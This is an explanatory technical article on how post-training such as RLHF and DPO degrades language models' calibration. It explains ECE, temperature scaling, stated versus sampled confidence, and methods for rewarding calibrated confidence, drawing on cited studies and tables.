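A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each group:

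$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 0.9 confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and answers another 40 with 0.6 confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) shows how large the gap can be. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

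A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If a model gets 70% of all questions right and always gives a confidence of 70%, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Papers group answers in different ways when computing ECE, so their ECE values are not directly comparable.

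### Why sharpening breaks calibration

Maximum likelihood training favours calibration. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its preferred answer on a certain kind of two-choice question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696 nats, and lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They argue that base models should be close to calibrated because training probably makes improvements this easy.

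Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%. Raising both probabilities to the third power gives 0.343 and 0.027, or about 93% and 7% after rescaling. A is still the top answer, so accuracy doesn't change, but the model is now 93% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. A temperature of 3 takes the cube root of each probability, which restores exactly 70% and 30% after rescaling.

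A reward for correctness alone, without a KL penalty, pushes the model even further, towards giving A every time.

Real post-training, however, does not sharpen uniformly. At its optimum, RLHF multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is the same as cubing only if the reward rises in fixed proportion to the log-probability. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and shows three questions on which the reference model gives A 70% and B 30%.

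| Reward | A and B after training | After a temperature of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A higher by 0.17 | 93% and 7% | 70% and 30% |
| Equal | 70% and 30% | 57% and 43% |
| B higher by 0.17 | 30% and 70% | 43% and 57% |

The temperature that corrects the probabilities on the first question distorts those on the second, which were already correct. On the third, training has reversed the ranking of the answers, and no temperature can make A the most probable again.

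### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers read a model's confidence in three ways, and post-training can affect each differently:

- the probability of the answer token, such as 0.93 for "B" in a multiple-choice question,
- agreement among samples, such as "Paris" in seven of ten answers, whatever the wording, and
- stated confidence, where the model writes that it is, say, 90% sure.

For a one-token answer, agreement among many samples at temperature 1 estimates the token's probability. With a chain of thought, agreement and token probability can differ greatly. Once the reasoning has reached 12, the token "12" may have a probability near 1, even if half of the model's other attempts end in 15.

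A model's stated confidence is generated text, so it depends on what training has taught the model to write about its own certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a public reward model's scores for answers with different wording. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers with expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged answers would mean that more than 99% of raters preferred the plain one. Training on such a reward would discourage hedging even when the model is often wrong. At higher temperatures, the models still expressed certainty more often than doubt.

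### Measurements from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. The RLHF versions looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. If the correction were exact, training would have raised a 70% probability to 89%. The researchers called the temperature test a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause damage that changing the temperature can't undo.

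The best-known example is GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. In OpenAI's report, the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the damage to calibration doesn't seem to reflect a loss of knowledge.

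*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Most of the commercial models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers used agreement among ten samples instead. They also fitted a single temperature to each set of confidences. The last two columns give the ECE of stated confidence when the model offered one guess or four.

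| Model and questions | Agreement | Agreement, with fitted temperature | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.334 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.097 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, science | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
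| ChatGPT, misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.317 | 0.389 | 0.203 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement in every row, and asking for four guesses usually improved its calibration a lot. Its advantage over agreement was less consistent in other models. With one guess, Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than agreement on two of the three question sets.

The fitted temperature removed only 14% to 31% of the error in agreement, which suggests that one temperature is often not enough. But this is a harsh test, because if all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is 1 and no temperature can lower it. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that instead predicts a separate temperature for each token, because the shift in calibration after RLHF can vary. The paper reports that this improved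 calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

Calibrating with a higher temperature need not make the text worse, because a developer can generate the answer at the usual temperature and apply the higher one only when computing the confidence.

### Current chat models

The loss of calibration persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and instruct versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The instruct versions were tested with and without the chat template to separate the effect of training from that of the format. The three middle columns show the ECE of the token probabilities.

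| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, template | Accuracy, base and instruct with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% and 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% and 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% and 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% and 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% and 58.1% |
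| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% and 74.5% |

Every instruct model was more accurate and worse calibrated than its base model, and training accounted for most of the loss of calibration. Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, which is about what it would have if it were certain of every answer. In each family, the larger instruct model was better calibrated than the smaller one, so these results may overstate the problem in much larger commercial models.

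The calibration of stated confidence also got worse. In Qwen3 30B, for example, the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.404 in the base model to 0.676 in the instruct model with the chat template. This doesn't contradict Tian and colleagues, who compared different kinds of confidence within tuned models and did not compare tuned models with their base versions. The new test was also harder, because the model had to state its confidence in each of four options, three of which were wrong. A model that wrote "95%" every time would have an ECE of 0.70.

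Average stated confidence was also 18 percentage points higher when an answer appeared as the model's own instead of the user's. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore improved calibration without retraining.

Calibration is also often worse in instruct models when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from base and instruct models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. Base models were well calibrated at nearly every size when they answered in a word or a sentence, while instruct models were often overconfident.

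Chain-of-thought reasoning upset calibration in mathematics even without post-training, but it made models underconfident rather than overconfident. On school mathematics problems, the base models' most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a modest lead over the others. If the most common answer gets 60% of the samples and is right almost every time, some sharpening would improve the model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues predicted this miscalibration because a model can adjust its confidence during training only if it can already predict its likely answers from the question, which it usually can't do when the answer follows a long chain of thought.

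### Which training stage does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts that instruction tuning can preserve calibration because, like pretraining, it uses maximum likelihood. The theory gives no such reason to expect this of preference training. Consistent with this, when they compared three versions of Mistral-7B, the base and instruction-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, while the DPO-trained version was much worse calibrated.

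But results from one family of models aren't enough to settle the question, and earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues named instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes. Both explanations could be right. Maximum likelihood training favours calibration on data like the training data, but a model that trains repeatedly on a small set of confident answers may memorise them and become overconfident on new questions.

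*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared the stages more directly by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with supervised training, GRPO and DPO. Supervised training gave an average ECE of 0.034 even though the model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the damage to calibration was reversible. But the training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the test and included exercises in judging answers, so the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. GRPO narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. For example, if a model is always 98% confident, raising its accuracy from 70% to 80% cuts the gap from 28 points to 18 without making its confidence any more informative.

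### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems to increase overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and found that the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model gave nearly the same confidence to every answer. The paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

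Developers could instead reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. One way is to subtract the Brier penalty from the reward. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states a confidence of $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $c = p$. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average, and stating 100% costs 0.30.

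In practice, this works less well than the formula suggests. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even with two methods that explicitly train calibration, stated confidence still clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests this happens because the model favors a few values so strongly at the start that training rarely explores others. If the model states 60% only once in 1,000 answers, 99% of eight-sample groups will contain no such answer for the reward to reinforce.

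That paper's remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model to use a wide range of confidence values, with targets based on its own repeated attempts at each question. A question it solves in six of ten attempts might get a target of 60%. According to the paper, this improved calibration on 16 benchmarks. CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoids sampling the confidence as text so that it can train the confidence directly with a gradient.

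It is less clear whether calibration has to reduce accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, while *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that CREDO achieved the best accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming. CREDO's developers ran that evaluation themselves, but there is no obvious reason why a separate confidence estimate should make the answers worse. Soft Preference Learning also improved the calibration of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, according to Slocum and colleagues.

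Evaluation can still favour overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score.

### Predicting human text

Calibration matters for whole texts as well as for answers. In the earlier example, the calibrated probabilities of 70% and 30% give an average loss of 0.61 nats, while the sharpened probabilities of 93% and 7% give 0.84. The sharpened model therefore predicts the same data worse.

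*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, news published after the models' development, instruction data, and conversations with assistants. The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine, even on the conversations, which most closely resemble their training data.

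The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection. The RLHF models still did worse, so the loss is more than a surface change that a little training can reverse. The ability may still be recoverable, though. The base models started ahead and received the same further training, so a gap could remain because the training was too short for the RLHF models to catch up.

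Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that the models trade predictive ability for reliable long outputs. A base model has to allow for everything a human writer might do next, but an assistant needs to avoid mistakes it can't recover from. If each token has a 0.1% chance of such a mistake, 37% of 1,000-token answers will be free of them, compared with 90% if the chance is 0.01%. A model can reduce the risk by keeping to passages that reliably lead to a good ending.

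The evidence comes from 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. Even with top-p sampling adjusted so that the base and RLHF models used a similar variety of n-grams, the RLHF responses shared far more long phrases. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of the RLHF responses to a prompt. These shared phrases tended to come in the same order, like the points of an outline, with more varied text between them. The RLHF model's internal states also made it easier to predict which tokens it would write up to three positions later.

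This shows that RLHF models write more predictable text, but it is weaker evidence that they plan it, because predictable text is easier to forecast from any internal state. The overlap was also greatest at the beginning and end of responses, where stock openings and conclusions would produce it without an outline. One could test whether the shared phrases hold an answer together by preventing the model from using one and checking whether the rest of the answer gets worse. If the phrases are only habits, the model should continue just as well without them.

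RLHF could also worsen prediction without any trade-off with reliability, because its objective rewards preferred responses and does not train the model to match any collection of text. Overconfidence does not fully explain the worse prediction either. On human text, the RLHF models spread non-negligible probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did, and they became extremely confident only on their own text. Raising the temperature would therefore probably not make them predict as well as the base models.

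A trade-off may still exist, since a model can't match the full variety of human writing while avoiding its mistakes. But the results of Soft Preference Learning suggest that current models lose more variety than necessary. A perplexity test on human text would show whether that method also preserves a model's ability to predict such text.
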